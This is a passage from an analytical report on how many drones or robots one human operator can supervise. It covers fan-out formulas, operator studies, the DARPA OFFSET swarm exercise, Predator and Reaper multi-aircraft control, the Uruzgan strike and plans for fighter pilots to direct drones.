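Crandall and Cummings then tested whether four published methods could have predicted this from sessions with just one team size, and none did so consistently. The original formula's estimate rose almost in line with the number of robots in the session, because neglect time did. People with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting the robots' routes, which cut neglect time short, while people with eight left each robot alone until it reached its goal. Interaction time differed by an average of only 2.3 seconds between teams of two and eight.

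The formula with waiting times gave steadier estimates, but they were too low, as expected if it counts time in the queue as work for the operator. A method that also included robot performance estimated three robots from most sessions and five from the sessions with six. The original formula came close only when the experimenters used measurements from sessions with six or eight robots, and by then they could have counted the objects instead of using the formula.

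As the team grew, the operators also got worse at choosing which robot to help next. A formula that uses only average times cannot account for this, because helping the wrong robot takes as long as helping the right one.

### What experienced military operators managed

Most of these experiments used students or other people who had never flown a drone in service. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested reserve soldiers with years of experience in a laboratory that resembled a military control room. Their results show how much the number of platforms one operator can handle depends on what "handle" means.

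In the first study, five operators only had to check that drones were working properly. With a paper checklist, checking one drone took five minutes, and the operators could not imagine supervising more than five. Showing all the drones on one screen with coloured fault indicators cut this to two minutes and let them supervise 10. With simpler indicators on the map, they managed 15 to 17. But when the researchers added graphs that helped operators find the cause of a fault, the number fell to 10, because the operators spent more time on each fault. A lower fan-out can therefore mean that operators are doing more of the job.

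Ten experienced operators then used drones for actual missions. With two drones linked so that one followed the other, they kept a moving vehicle locked in view 42% of the time, compared with 31% with one drone. Many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up. Three drones were too many. In four-minute scenarios, the operators had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the end, and the other three had only some success.

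The same researchers found that one person could check 15 drones but struggled to carry out missions with three. The difference comes from how long the operator could look away from each drone. An engine fault stays on the display until someone reads it, but during a mission a car can leave a building and be gone within seconds.

### One operator or a team

Porat and colleagues next compared single operators with teams that had one person per drone. Both groups watched a building, reported vehicles entering and leaving, and followed up on suspicious ones. Some of the single operators, but none of the teams, had a set of tools, such as one that moved the camera automatically through a list of points.

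| | Two people, 2 drones | One person, 2 drones | One person with tools, 2 drones | Three people, 3 drones | One person with tools, 3 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicles entering | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed suspicious vehicles | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Vehicles reported more than once | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
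| Time to settle into the mission | 10 min | 6 min | 2 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |

With two drones, the second person added almost nothing. Teams found the mission calm to the point of boredom, while single operators found it challenging but were not overloaded. With three drones, teams missed fewer vehicles than single operators, but they took much longer to get organised and reported a quarter of the vehicles more than once. With four drones, neither arrangement worked well. Single operators felt lost and sometimes ignored one of the video feeds, and teams talked constantly and filed many duplicate reports.

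Teams had a clearer advantage when driving a ground robot. When one person steered the robot along a border fence and another watched for hazards, they missed 3% of obstacles and 2% of hazards on the fence. A person doing both jobs missed 6% of obstacles and 5% of hazards, and took three times as long to identify a hazard. A lone operator has to divide visual attention between the two jobs, and the robot needs steering nearly all the time, so its neglect time is close to zero.

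Porat and colleagues conclude that teams generally do better, except when tasks are similar or the areas of interest overlap. The evidence fits this, but it comes from very few people. The comparison with three drones had eight operators, enough for at most two separate teams of three. It also doesn't account for the extra people a team needs. Three people who miss 1% of vehicles do better than one person who misses 3%, but an armed force might prefer to leave one person on the task and have the other two watch another building.

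### One pilot and several Predators

The US Air Force tried multi-aircraft control with real aircraft before most of this research appeared. Its article *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes a four-day test in September 2005, in which one pilot controlled two and then four Predator drones over southern Nevada. The control system entered operational use in March 2006 with a flight over Iraq, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*. Pilots trained on it during real missions and had worked up to three aircraft at once. They expected to reach four by January 2007.

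The plan was that only one aircraft at a time would need the pilot's close attention. The pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three flew near fixed targets, where they had long neglect times. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator to run the camera, so four Predators needed five people instead of eight, and the pilot's fan-out of four applied only to flying. Officers praised the interface and the pilots' situation awareness, but the published accounts include no error rates.

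The practice does not seem to have spread. Hoffman (2009) reported in *Air Force Times* that May that the service flew each Predator with its own crew and ground station, although its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, wanted pilots to fly more than one. That year, *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit* in Air & Space Forces Magazine described multi-aircraft control as still being tested in Nevada. It is unclear why the 2006 system had not become normal practice. Possible reasons include overloaded pilots, technical faults, cost and the demand for attention in a busy war. The Predator's history is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument about fan-out.

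The Air Force's main motive for multi-aircraft control was a shortage of pilots. In a briefing, Mathewson (2009) estimated that 50 continuous Reaper patrols would need 570 pilots under existing practice but 150 with multi-aircraft control and more automation. Sharing pilots between aircraft would save only 125 of those 420 pilots. Automating half of the patrols would save 225, and no longer needing pilots for aircraft in transit would save the other 70.

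Pilots were also a small part of the workforce. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of 2009 put the staff for its drone programme at nearly 15,000, of whom about 1,650 were pilots. About 5,500 maintained the aircraft, and about 5,300 processed and analysed what the drones collected. Letting one pilot fly four aircraft does not reduce the amount of video they send back, and may increase it.

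Interest in the idea has since returned. Roza (2024), in *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict*, reports that one pilot and one sensor operator from Air Force Special Operations Command controlled three Reapers on 6 December 2023. This went further than the Predator system by having one sensor operator serve all three aircraft. But the crew did it for only about 30 minutes, according to SOFX's *AFSOC advances with three MQ-9 Reapers controlled by single crew*. Operators in Porat's study struggled with three video feeds within four minutes when all three mattered, so what the Reapers' cameras showed is at least as important as the number of aircraft.

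### Whether there is a number at all

No universal number exists, because fan-out depends on the task, the platform's autonomy and how much error the commander will accept. The same person may be able to check 15 drones and follow one vehicle with two drones, but fail to guard a building with three. *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012), a study for Canada's defence department, found that adding vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but had inconsistent effects on performance.

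Mixed fleets make a single number even less meaningful. The order in which an operator helps identical drones on identical tasks matters little, but it can matter a great deal when one drone is for surveillance and another is armed. Switching between different drones also takes time while the operator recalls what each was doing. In simulations by Nehme and Cummings, changing from identical vehicles to a mixture sometimes improved performance, which the number of vehicles alone would not have predicted. This happened only when the mixture kept the operator less busy and the operator chose a suitable order for helping the vehicles.

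Some researchers doubt that the ratio of drones to operators is a useful goal. Porat and colleagues recount an argument by Hancock and others that a person controlling several drones demonstrates "what design can do, not what design should do". John Senders replied that good displays could make it practical for one person to control several machines, and that the ratio stops mattering if the whole team works as one flexible system. Porat and colleagues came to a similar view, and moved from asking how many drones one person can control to asking how to divide missions among several people.

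Even without a universal limit, researchers can find the limit for a given mission, with a stated tolerance for misses and delays, by adding platforms until performance stops improving, as Crandall and Cummings did. That requires many trials, but it gives a better answer than any of the formulas. The formulas are still useful for comparing designs. If a new display cuts interaction time from 30 seconds to 20, the basic estimate rises from 11 platforms to 16. Neither figure is reliable, but the new display probably does let one operator handle more platforms.

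The objection should therefore count most against claims that give only a number. "One operator can control ten drones" could mean that one person can watch ten fuel gauges, or approve ten strikes without having time to refuse any. A military buyer would need to know the mission, how long the test lasted, how often several drones needed help at once, and what the operator missed.

The calculations also assume that every platform needs separate attention. If one order can direct a whole group, interaction time doesn't grow with each added platform. This is how one person could direct about 100 robots in a field exercise.

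## Giving orders to groups instead of single platforms

An operator can direct a whole group with a single order by calling a play, known in some systems as a tactic. A play is a named group behaviour, such as searching a building, that software turns into orders for each platform. The word comes from team sports, where someone calls a play and every trained player knows what to do.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman argued for this kind of delegation in 2007. They wanted operators to be able to instruct automation as flexibly as a supervisor instructs staff. A busy operator could name only the play and the place, while one with more time or less trust in the automation could also choose the drones and the route. They acknowledged that unless the automation becomes more competent, specifying less reduces the operator's work but makes the results less predictable.

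Suppose 100 drones have to search 20 buildings, five to a building, and each order takes ten seconds. Ordering each drone separately would take about 17 minutes, but calling one play per building would take just over three. Sending ten drones to each building would still take only 20 orders, because the number of orders depends on the number of buildings.

The number of faults still depends on the number of drones. If one drone in 20 gets stuck, an operator with 100 drones will have about five stuck drones, whether the orders went to groups or to single drones. Plays therefore let one operator control more drones only if the software also handles most of the faults.

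### One order from start to finish

A detailed public example comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that tried out large groups of small robots in mock towns built for army training. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describe a common play of one of its two main teams, the surveillance of a building. It runs as follows:

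1. The operator points to a building on a three-dimensional map and calls the play.
2. A central program, the dispatcher, looks for free drones with the right cameras. It needs four that look forwards, for the walls, and one that looks down, for the roof. It picks the suitable drones closest to the building.
3. Each drone climbs to a random height between 25 and 50 metres and plans its own route. The planning method is partly random, so the drones tend to find different routes.
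4. A drone that cannot find a clear route hovers and tries again, which uses up its battery.
5. At the building, the drones with forward cameras descend, often to about five metres above the ground, and look for objects of interest.
6. The drones fly back to where they took off. One that runs low on battery goes back early, and another can take its place.
7. If the play fails, a synthetic voice tells the operator.

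The software has to replace drones automatically because their batteries last only 10 to 20 minutes. With 100 drones in the air for 15 minutes each, one would return about every nine seconds. The software handles the return flight and the substitution, but people at the launch area change the batteries by hand.

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), the operator could still choose particular drones by name for a play, stop a play, send a drone home or "nudge" a stuck drone so that it climbs before planning a new route. Each action takes time, and choosing drones by name takes the most.

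### What the operator gives up

The operator in this system works from icons on a map and never sees the building itself. The icons can be up to five metres out of position. The software hides objects it rates as less relevant, so the map acts as an alert filter for the whole group. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was short and drones often lost contact. Inside buildings, the robots had no contact at all.

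This filtering was unusually easy in OFFSET because printed square codes, similar to QR codes, stood in for bombs, enemy fighters, civilians and clues. If a drone read a code correctly, there was no doubt about what it had found. Software that had to recognise a real armed person would produce false alarms and misses. Adams and colleagues accept that this could add to the operator's workload, though how much is unknown. The exercise therefore tested group orders largely without the errors that make filtered alerts hard to judge.

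The operator also loses some control over which drones do what. The dispatcher chooses drones by equipment and distance, and doesn't account for other reasons to prefer one drone to another. This became dangerous when the team mixed real and simulated drones on the same map. The dispatcher assigned both kinds to plays, and at one point a commander had to select only simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew.

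Plans written before the mission were even harder to change. Commanders could start each phase when conditions seemed right, but had no practical way to amend the plan as new information arrived. They responded to surprises by calling new plays alongside the plan.

People also lose track of individual drones when they supervise them one by one. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. They paused the simulation to ask the pilots about the drones and the mission, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

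| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone in 7 minutes | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The pilots' knowledge of the drones fell much more than their knowledge of the mission. One pilot rearranged routes when there were few drones but prioritized keeping them all safe when the fleet was large. Two pilots asked for a way to control drones in groups, for example by building. They had already begun to think about the job in the terms of a play, which suggests that group orders give up information that operators of large fleets cannot track anyway.

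With only six pilots, the exact scores mean little. The drop in coverage per drone at 15 drones may also be partly an artifact of the test, because the drones together covered about 480 of the 532 points and had few left to find.

### The final OFFSET exercise

OFFSET's last field exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. The team led by Raytheon BBN brought 139 small multirotor drones and 44 wheeled ground robots, 183 vehicles in all. They were cheap commercial models that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The team could add simulated vehicles, which appeared on the operator's map beside the real ones and took the same orders.

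In the mission's three phases, the robots searched the town for information, located an important target, and secured it. Simulated bombs and enemies could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it, and many were disabled before they got far.

One operator, called the swarm commander, directed the group from a room with no view of the vehicles. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, and could turn, enlarge or move the model with hand controllers. Pointing at a vehicle showed its battery level, equipment, current play and planned route. Side panels listed the plays in progress and the threats found so far.

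Two people took turns as commander. Researchers collected workload data in twelve shifts, eight of them in the mock town. Because of rain, the other four took place in a hotel conference room and used only simulated vehicles.

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but one person passed 100 vehicles only when simulated ones were counted. On 16 November, with visitors watching, one commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander's total for the shift reached 103. On the last day the team sent out 110 vehicles, but two commanders divided the town between them. These counts are totals over a period, so fewer vehicles were active at any one moment.

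Other people helped the commander by watching for safety hazards, changing batteries, reviving disabled drones, running the dispatcher and relaying radio messages. As with the Air Force's Predators, having one person in command is a poor guide to how many people the whole operation needs.

### How often the commanders were overloaded

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined these into a workload score from 0 to 100 and classed a score of 60 or more as overload. This happened in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1%. (The published figure is 3.2%, because the calculation divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.)

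The estimates show overload in eight of the twelve shifts, with far more in some shifts than in others. The small overall percentage is therefore consistent with the paper's statement that workload crossed the threshold "frequently".

| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
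| 11th, 16:30 | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 11th, 18:00 | 17, later 93, simulated | 0% |
| 12th, 08:30 | 55 real, 25 simulated | 3.3% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 14th, 08:00 | Up to 93 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 (visitors) | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 (network faults) | Between 30 and 125, changing during the shift | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 31 real | 0% |
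| 18th, 10:00 | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% |

The commanders spent about 31 minutes of roughly 17 hours in overload. Much of this came in concentrated periods, which an average over many hours does not show. While the visitors watched on the 16th, 16% of the estimates showed overload. The longest unbroken spell, on the 17th, lasted four and a quarter minutes.

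Overload did not rise with the number of vehicles. The highest share of overload came in a shift with only 26 simulated vehicles, and a later shift with the same number had none. One would expect this if plays keep the number of orders from rising with the number of platforms, but so many other things changed between shifts that the evidence is only suggestive.

The commanders' own explanations are more informative. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic choice of vehicles and had to pick vehicles by hand for every play. A commander also described being "stuck in the mud" at such times, with no attention left for larger decisions. When the mobile network slowed, the map fell at least half a minute behind and the team carried on "flying blind". Placing a robot within about two feet of an object was also slow, and so was answering colleagues who switched between asking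 for information and asking for new orders.

The peak in workload during the shift on the 17th fits this account. It came when network faults had kept almost all the real drones on the ground, and the commander was trying to give detailed orders to simulated ones while the system kept failing. Very few vehicles were doing anything useful at the time. By contrast, starting a prepared plan made one commander anxious but took little effort.

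Launching many vehicles at once also creates work. On the 16th, vehicles blocked one another above the crowded launch area. The commander would normally have waited for them to clear the blockage themselves, but stepped in early because visitors were watching, and the first overload followed. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which a robot group's performance rose with its size, then levelled off and fell as the robots got in each other's way. A single order can therefore send out more drones than the airspace can hold, even if the operator can manage them.

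### How far to trust the workload scores

Both commanders had helped build the system. They had worked on the project since October 2017 and typically used the headset for three to eight hours a week. They knew why the route planner might choose a strange path and could sometimes fix a fault during a mission, which an ordinary soldier could not do. Their results show what two experts can do, but give little idea of how a newly trained operator would perform.

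The software that estimated workload had been trained on people doing a different task, in which they supervised a single simulated aircraft while also tracking a target, managing resources and handling communications. The team used it because nobody could build a reliable model of normal and excessive load for a mission that changed every day.

Several of its inputs were also missing. The headset had no eye tracker and did not fit over one, so the researchers never measured visual load, which one commander considered the largest part of the job. They used a fixed average from a model instead, and did the same for speech data missing from several shifts. The noise meter produced good readings in only five shifts, and for only 22% of the data in those shifts, so the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings.

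These problems could make the scores too low or too high. A fixed value for visual load cannot rise when the map suddenly fills with icons, so the software may have missed some overload. Stress seems to have raised the physical load scores, which depend on heart rate and breathing. During one overload on the 16th, the physical score passed 60, although the commander was not moving nearly enough to explain it. The commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the software's, averaging 33 against 47, which could mean that the software overestimated their load or that they underestimated it.

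The 3.1% is therefore a rough figure, and it measures effort, not how well the commanders did the job. Adams and colleagues conclude that the commanders completed their missions, but the exercise had no comparison group, such as a larger crew or operators who controlled each vehicle separately. The stronger evidence for plays is that the commanders used them for shifts of up to three and a half hours and could say precisely when the method stopped working.

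### Delivery drones that need almost no orders

Adams's laboratory at Oregon State University later studied a job that involved far less commanding. For *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested pilots from Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, in the company's simulator. The drones took delivery orders, flew and landed by themselves. The pilot watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and in the test could only pause new flights.

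Six pilots completed usable hour-long trials, one with about 30 drones in the air and one with an average of 76. Their estimated workload was about 29 out of 100 in both and never came near the overload threshold of 60. The study concludes that this debunks the theory that more drones make a pilot's performance worse.

The result is believable for this job, but the conclusion is too broad. The pilots gave no orders to individual drones, so adding drones gave them almost nothing more to do. In the busy trial, 54% of their glances went to the display of crewed aircraft and 19% to the display of their own drones. Every pilot also did the quieter trial first, so practice may have offset some of the extra load. A job in which each drone might get stuck, be shot at or need a decision about force would be a much harder test of the theory.

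The researchers had expected workload to rise slowly with the number of drones, because people can scan a display efficiently. Their model was

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

where w is the workload, a is the load of monitoring one drone, and n is the number of drones. Going from 30 to 76 drones should then add about 17%. The full model, which included the aircraft encounters and the weather, predicted scores of about 78 and 92, both well into overload. The measured scores were less than half as high and showed no rise.

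The model was especially inaccurate on visual load, predicting 33 to 40 when estimates that used an eye tracker gave about 11. The OFFSET team had filled in its missing visual scores from a different model built with the same software, so those scores may have been very inaccurate too.

Pilots could miss important information even when their workload was low. In the quieter trials, the weather report changed to show winds strong enough that pilots should have paused flights. About two minutes later, four of the six pilots had not paused them and did not say that they expected to. Three of those four still gave a wrong answer more than five minutes after the change.

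The study nevertheless reports situation awareness scores above 92%. Twelve of the questions, two-thirds of the total, asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or expected its operation to change. A pilot who noticed nothing and always answered no would have got ten of these twelve right. The two that required the pilot to notice the weather were the better test, and most of the pilots got at least one of them wrong in the quieter trial.

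OFFSET's commanders struggled when the automation required their input too often, while Wing's pilots had so little to do that several overlooked the one event that required action.

### Ukraine's multi-drone control

Ukrainian forces now use a simpler form of group control at the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system for delivering cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, which Russian forces often jam. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes.

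Under this arrangement, the operator gives a group order for the part of the flight where the drones have similar tasks. The last few minutes are harder to automate because the operator may have to find a small position, avoid trees and judge whether it is safe to drop the load.

The manual part also limits how many deliveries one operator can complete. If it takes three minutes per drone, the operator can complete at most 20 deliveries an hour, and drones that arrive less than three minutes apart have to wait. A larger group would only leave more drones waiting. Staggering the takeoffs helps spread out the arrivals, but wind or a detour could still bring two drones to their destinations at the same time.

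The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't say how many deliveries the battalion made before, how many drones each operator controlled, or how many drones were lost. The battalion might also have received more drones or had better weather that month. The announcement is good evidence that soldiers use the system in combat, but weak evidence of how much group control itself helped.

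### The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The United States wants to go further and let commanders give group orders in ordinary language. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in January for software that turns voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet. Companies that fail any of a series of increasingly difficult trials drop out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon group behind the project, wants people to state their desired effects, limits, timing and priorities instead of clicking through menus.

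The orchestrator is supposed to coordinate different kinds of vehicle that make some decisions for themselves, which is much more ambitious than the Navy's earlier group exercises. One of these used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another used movements choreographed in advance (Defense One, 2026).

Orders in plain language could spare operators some of the work that OFFSET's commanders disliked, such as searching for enough suitable drones to fill a play. They could also introduce new errors. A play on a menu has a fixed meaning, which operators can learn and rehearse in a simulator. But if an operator gives the order "watch the buildings by the river", the software has to decide which buildings to watch, for how long and with how many drones. Operators may save little time if they have to check that interpretation, but if they don't check it, they may discover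 a mistake only when the drones arrive in the wrong place.

Donovan also wants the operator always to understand what the system is doing and why. That is hard to achieve with large groups and faster operations. The OFFSET interface let the commander inspect any vehicle's play and route, but nobody could inspect a hundred of them in the time available. A more realistic aim might be for the operator to understand each group's task and learn promptly of any vehicle that departs from it.

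No results are public yet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carries a Pentagon announcement from 19 November that the programme had advanced. In it, a Navy official says the software being developed will "cut operator workload", but the announcement gives no figures for workload, fleet size or errors. The Pentagon promises to publish the results when the challenge ends. The most useful results would be how often the software carried out an order as the operator meant it, and how often the operator had to go back to choosing vehicles one by one.

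## How overload builds up and what relieves it

Group orders reduce the number of commands an operator has to give, but several drones can still have problems at once, and overload often starts this way. An operator who easily handles one problem at a time then has to leave some unattended, and they tend to get worse in the meantime.

### How a surge creates more work

Suppose an operator is directing four drones when one loses its radio link, one marks a vehicle, one runs low on fuel and one flies into bad weather. The operator starts with the lost link. Switching to the marked vehicle takes extra time, because the operator has to recall where that drone was and what it was looking for. Meanwhile, the operator also has to remember the fuel problem.

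Resumption lag is the time a person takes to resume a task after an interruption. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, measured it in 25 military students who commanded a simulated convoy escort. The researchers interrupted the students with another task. After returning to the convoy without help from software, the students took a median of 4 seconds to make a simple decision and 11 seconds to make one with several options.

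Attention also narrows under overload. In Army tests that Shanker and Richtel (2011) describe in *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly*, soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often failed to see targets around them. Even people looking at the right screen can miss something in plain view because they are attending to something else (inattentional blindness), or miss a change that happens during a brief break in their view (change blindness).

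Meanwhile the operator's situation awareness decays, because the operator knows each drone's status only as of the last look at it. Late responses create more work. The drone that was low on fuel needed a single order to fly home. Three minutes later it may no longer be able to get there, in which case the operator has to find somewhere for it to land and send another drone to cover its road.

To see how much the timing matters, suppose four drones raise 16 problems in an hour. Each problem takes the operator 10 seconds to switch to and 30 seconds to fix. A problem that waits more than a minute gets worse and takes another 30 seconds.

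| | Problems spread evenly | Problems in four bursts of four |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for help | None | 2.5 minutes |
| Time to clear each burst | – | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Operator's total working time | 10.7 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
| Share of the hour spent working | 18% | 24% |

Average utilisation in both hours is far below the 70% at which performance reportedly starts to suffer. But in each burst one drone waits two and a half minutes, which could be long enough to lose it or its target.

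Averages also hid surges in the OFFSET exercise, where commanders were overloaded only about 3% of the time but once for more than four minutes without a break. Questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX miss surges too, because they give one set of ratings for a whole task. Brain recordings can follow load from moment to moment. Shanker and Richtel report that at George Mason University, electrical brain activity known as theta spiked as researchers gave people more drones and faster instructions. Raja Parasuraman, who helped direct the work, called theta a usual sign of extreme overload, although a spike does not show that the person made a mistake.

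### After-effects of a change in load

The load just before a task may also affect how hard the task feels. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested this in two online studies with 34 people in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip. Participants then said which of four colours it had been and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

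In the first study, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. Compared with when the number had stayed the same, reported workload was equal or higher after a small decrease and equal or lower after a small increase. Hunt and colleagues conclude that the effects of earlier effort linger when a group shrinks and that people can adjust gradually to a group that grows slowly. Neither change had much effect on accuracy.

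The second study raised or lowered the number of drones by 4 to 16 for 18 participants. When the change was eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. The after-effects on reported workload were weaker when the changes were larger. Participants described large increases as surprising or stressful, and one said that a sudden rise "increased my stress and decreased performance".

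The drop in accuracy after a big jump is the more useful result for military operators. The workload results may reflect participants' previous ratings rather than residue, because they had rated another clip only seconds earlier. Someone who has just rated the workload of 12 drones a 5 may be reluctant to give 10 drones a 4, and someone who has just given 8 drones a 3 may be reluctant to give a higher rating. This would produce both after-effects without any lingering effort. Hunt and colleagues had also predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its normal level. They found the reverse, but count the prediction as supported because they think a large jump shocks people into a mental reset.

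The task also differed greatly from supervising a mission, because participants gave no orders and only had to spot a vanished drone, which software could usually do for them. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The seven-second clips were also too short to show whether an operator is still tired ten minutes after an attack. Changes in workload are not always harmful, either. The paper cites a 2020 drone-control experiment in which people did better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant.

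### The Uruzgan strike

US officers have blamed overload for one of the worst drone-related mistakes of the war in Afghanistan. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying civilians in Uruzgan province. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The helicopter crews acted largely on information from a Predator drone crew in Nevada that had followed the vehicles for three and a half hours.

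The Predator's pilot, camera operator and mission coordinator had only one aircraft to manage, but most of their load came from communication. They watched the video, spoke by radio to the air controller of an American unit on the ground, and read typed messages from a team of video analysts in Florida. Shanker and Richtel report that the crew took part in dozens of message and radio exchanges, under intense pressure to protect the soldiers. A senior officer briefed on the inquiry called "information overload" an accurate description and thought slowing down would have prevented the deaths.

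*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory and published by Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the exchanges from the US investigation file. At 5:34 a.m. the analysts reported a possible weapon, and the pilot immediately passed this on. Two minutes later they reported at least one child. The camera operator swore and asked where. The pilot wanted to know why the analysts hadn't said "possible child", and why they were quicker to report children than rifles. When the analysts reported two children, the pilot told the air controller about two "possible children".

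At 7:10 the analysts wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, then added that they were too far away to be flanking the soldiers. The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The crew never passed the analysts' assessment to the ground unit, whose commander could not see the video.

When the vehicles later stopped for repairs for at least half an hour, the analysts counted 21 men, no women and two possible children, and the pilot passed this on. The crew and the air controller then discussed the children's ages and settled on early teens, and the analysts soon revised the two possible children to one adolescent. Even this revised count did not reach the helicopter pilots. Drone Wars UK's *Drones and the ‘propensity to kinetic action’* (2012) quotes the investigation file, in which these pilots testified that they would not have fired on a convoy with adolescents without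 clearance from their superiors.

Overload explains this sequence poorly. An overloaded crew might have missed the messages about children, but this crew read them and argued with them. An overloaded crew would probably have missed signs of threat as well as signs of innocence, but this one readily accepted signs of threat and challenged signs of innocence. The crew also had a long pause in which to reconsider. The investigators found a "propensity/bias for kinetic operations" (using force) and concluded that it had skewed the crew's reports.

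Overload could still have made the bias worse, since busy people have less attention for questioning a first impression. It isn't possible to separate the two effects using the transcripts. But bias seems to be the main cause, and the way the units communicated gave it more influence. The analysts had no direct link to the air controller, so their judgements reached the ground only through a crew that disagreed with them. When the commander asked for aircraft as a precaution, the request reached the helicopter crews as a report that soldiers were already in contact with the enemy.

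A command post in Kandahar could have intervened. Its night duty officer usually monitored eight to ten operations, but this was the main one that night. The officer, who had been in the job for three weeks, watched the video from time to time and did not wake anyone senior. The general who led the investigation called this "a pretty passive kind of watching", which sounds more like the problem of quiet missions than overload.

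The cause affects which remedy would have worked. A direct line from the analysts to the ground commander might have saved the people in the vehicles, but software that reminded the crew to read the analysts' messages would not have helped.

Shanker and Richtel also describe a military job that better fits the word "overload". At Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, a 25-year-old lieutenant watched ten overhead screens for 12 hours a day, with as many as 30 chats open, a telephone at one ear and a pilot's voice in the other. They don't say how often someone in that job misses a message, and the military may not know.

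### Fighter pilots who also direct drones

The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots, whose job is already demanding, also command uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) that will fly with them. The service has ordered two designs into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*.

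An F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 drone in flight for the first time in early October 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave it high-level directives (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Navy F-35 pilots had already directed several drones at once in a simulator (Fletcher, 2026, *Navy F35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*).

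Nobody has settled how many drones each pilot will direct. Trevithick reports proposals ranging from three to eight per crewed fighter. In March 2023 General Mark Kelly, who then led the Air Force's combat command, advised starting with one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its later article *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reports a much more optimistic view from January 2025. Major General Joseph Kunkel, the service's director of force design, said fairly simple automation had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use more drones than planners had expected. The head of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, said the jet could already control eight. Neither gave figures for workload or mistakes.

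Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, was less confident in December 2026. He said the service risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected all the sensors, and that pilots would need a relatively simple set of decisions.

Both generals could be right, because Kunkel was talking about how easily a pilot can use the drones and Cropsey about how much information they send back. Simple commands don't reduce that information. A pilot might use one order to send eight drones to search an area and then receive eight sets of radar tracks, warnings and requests to fire.

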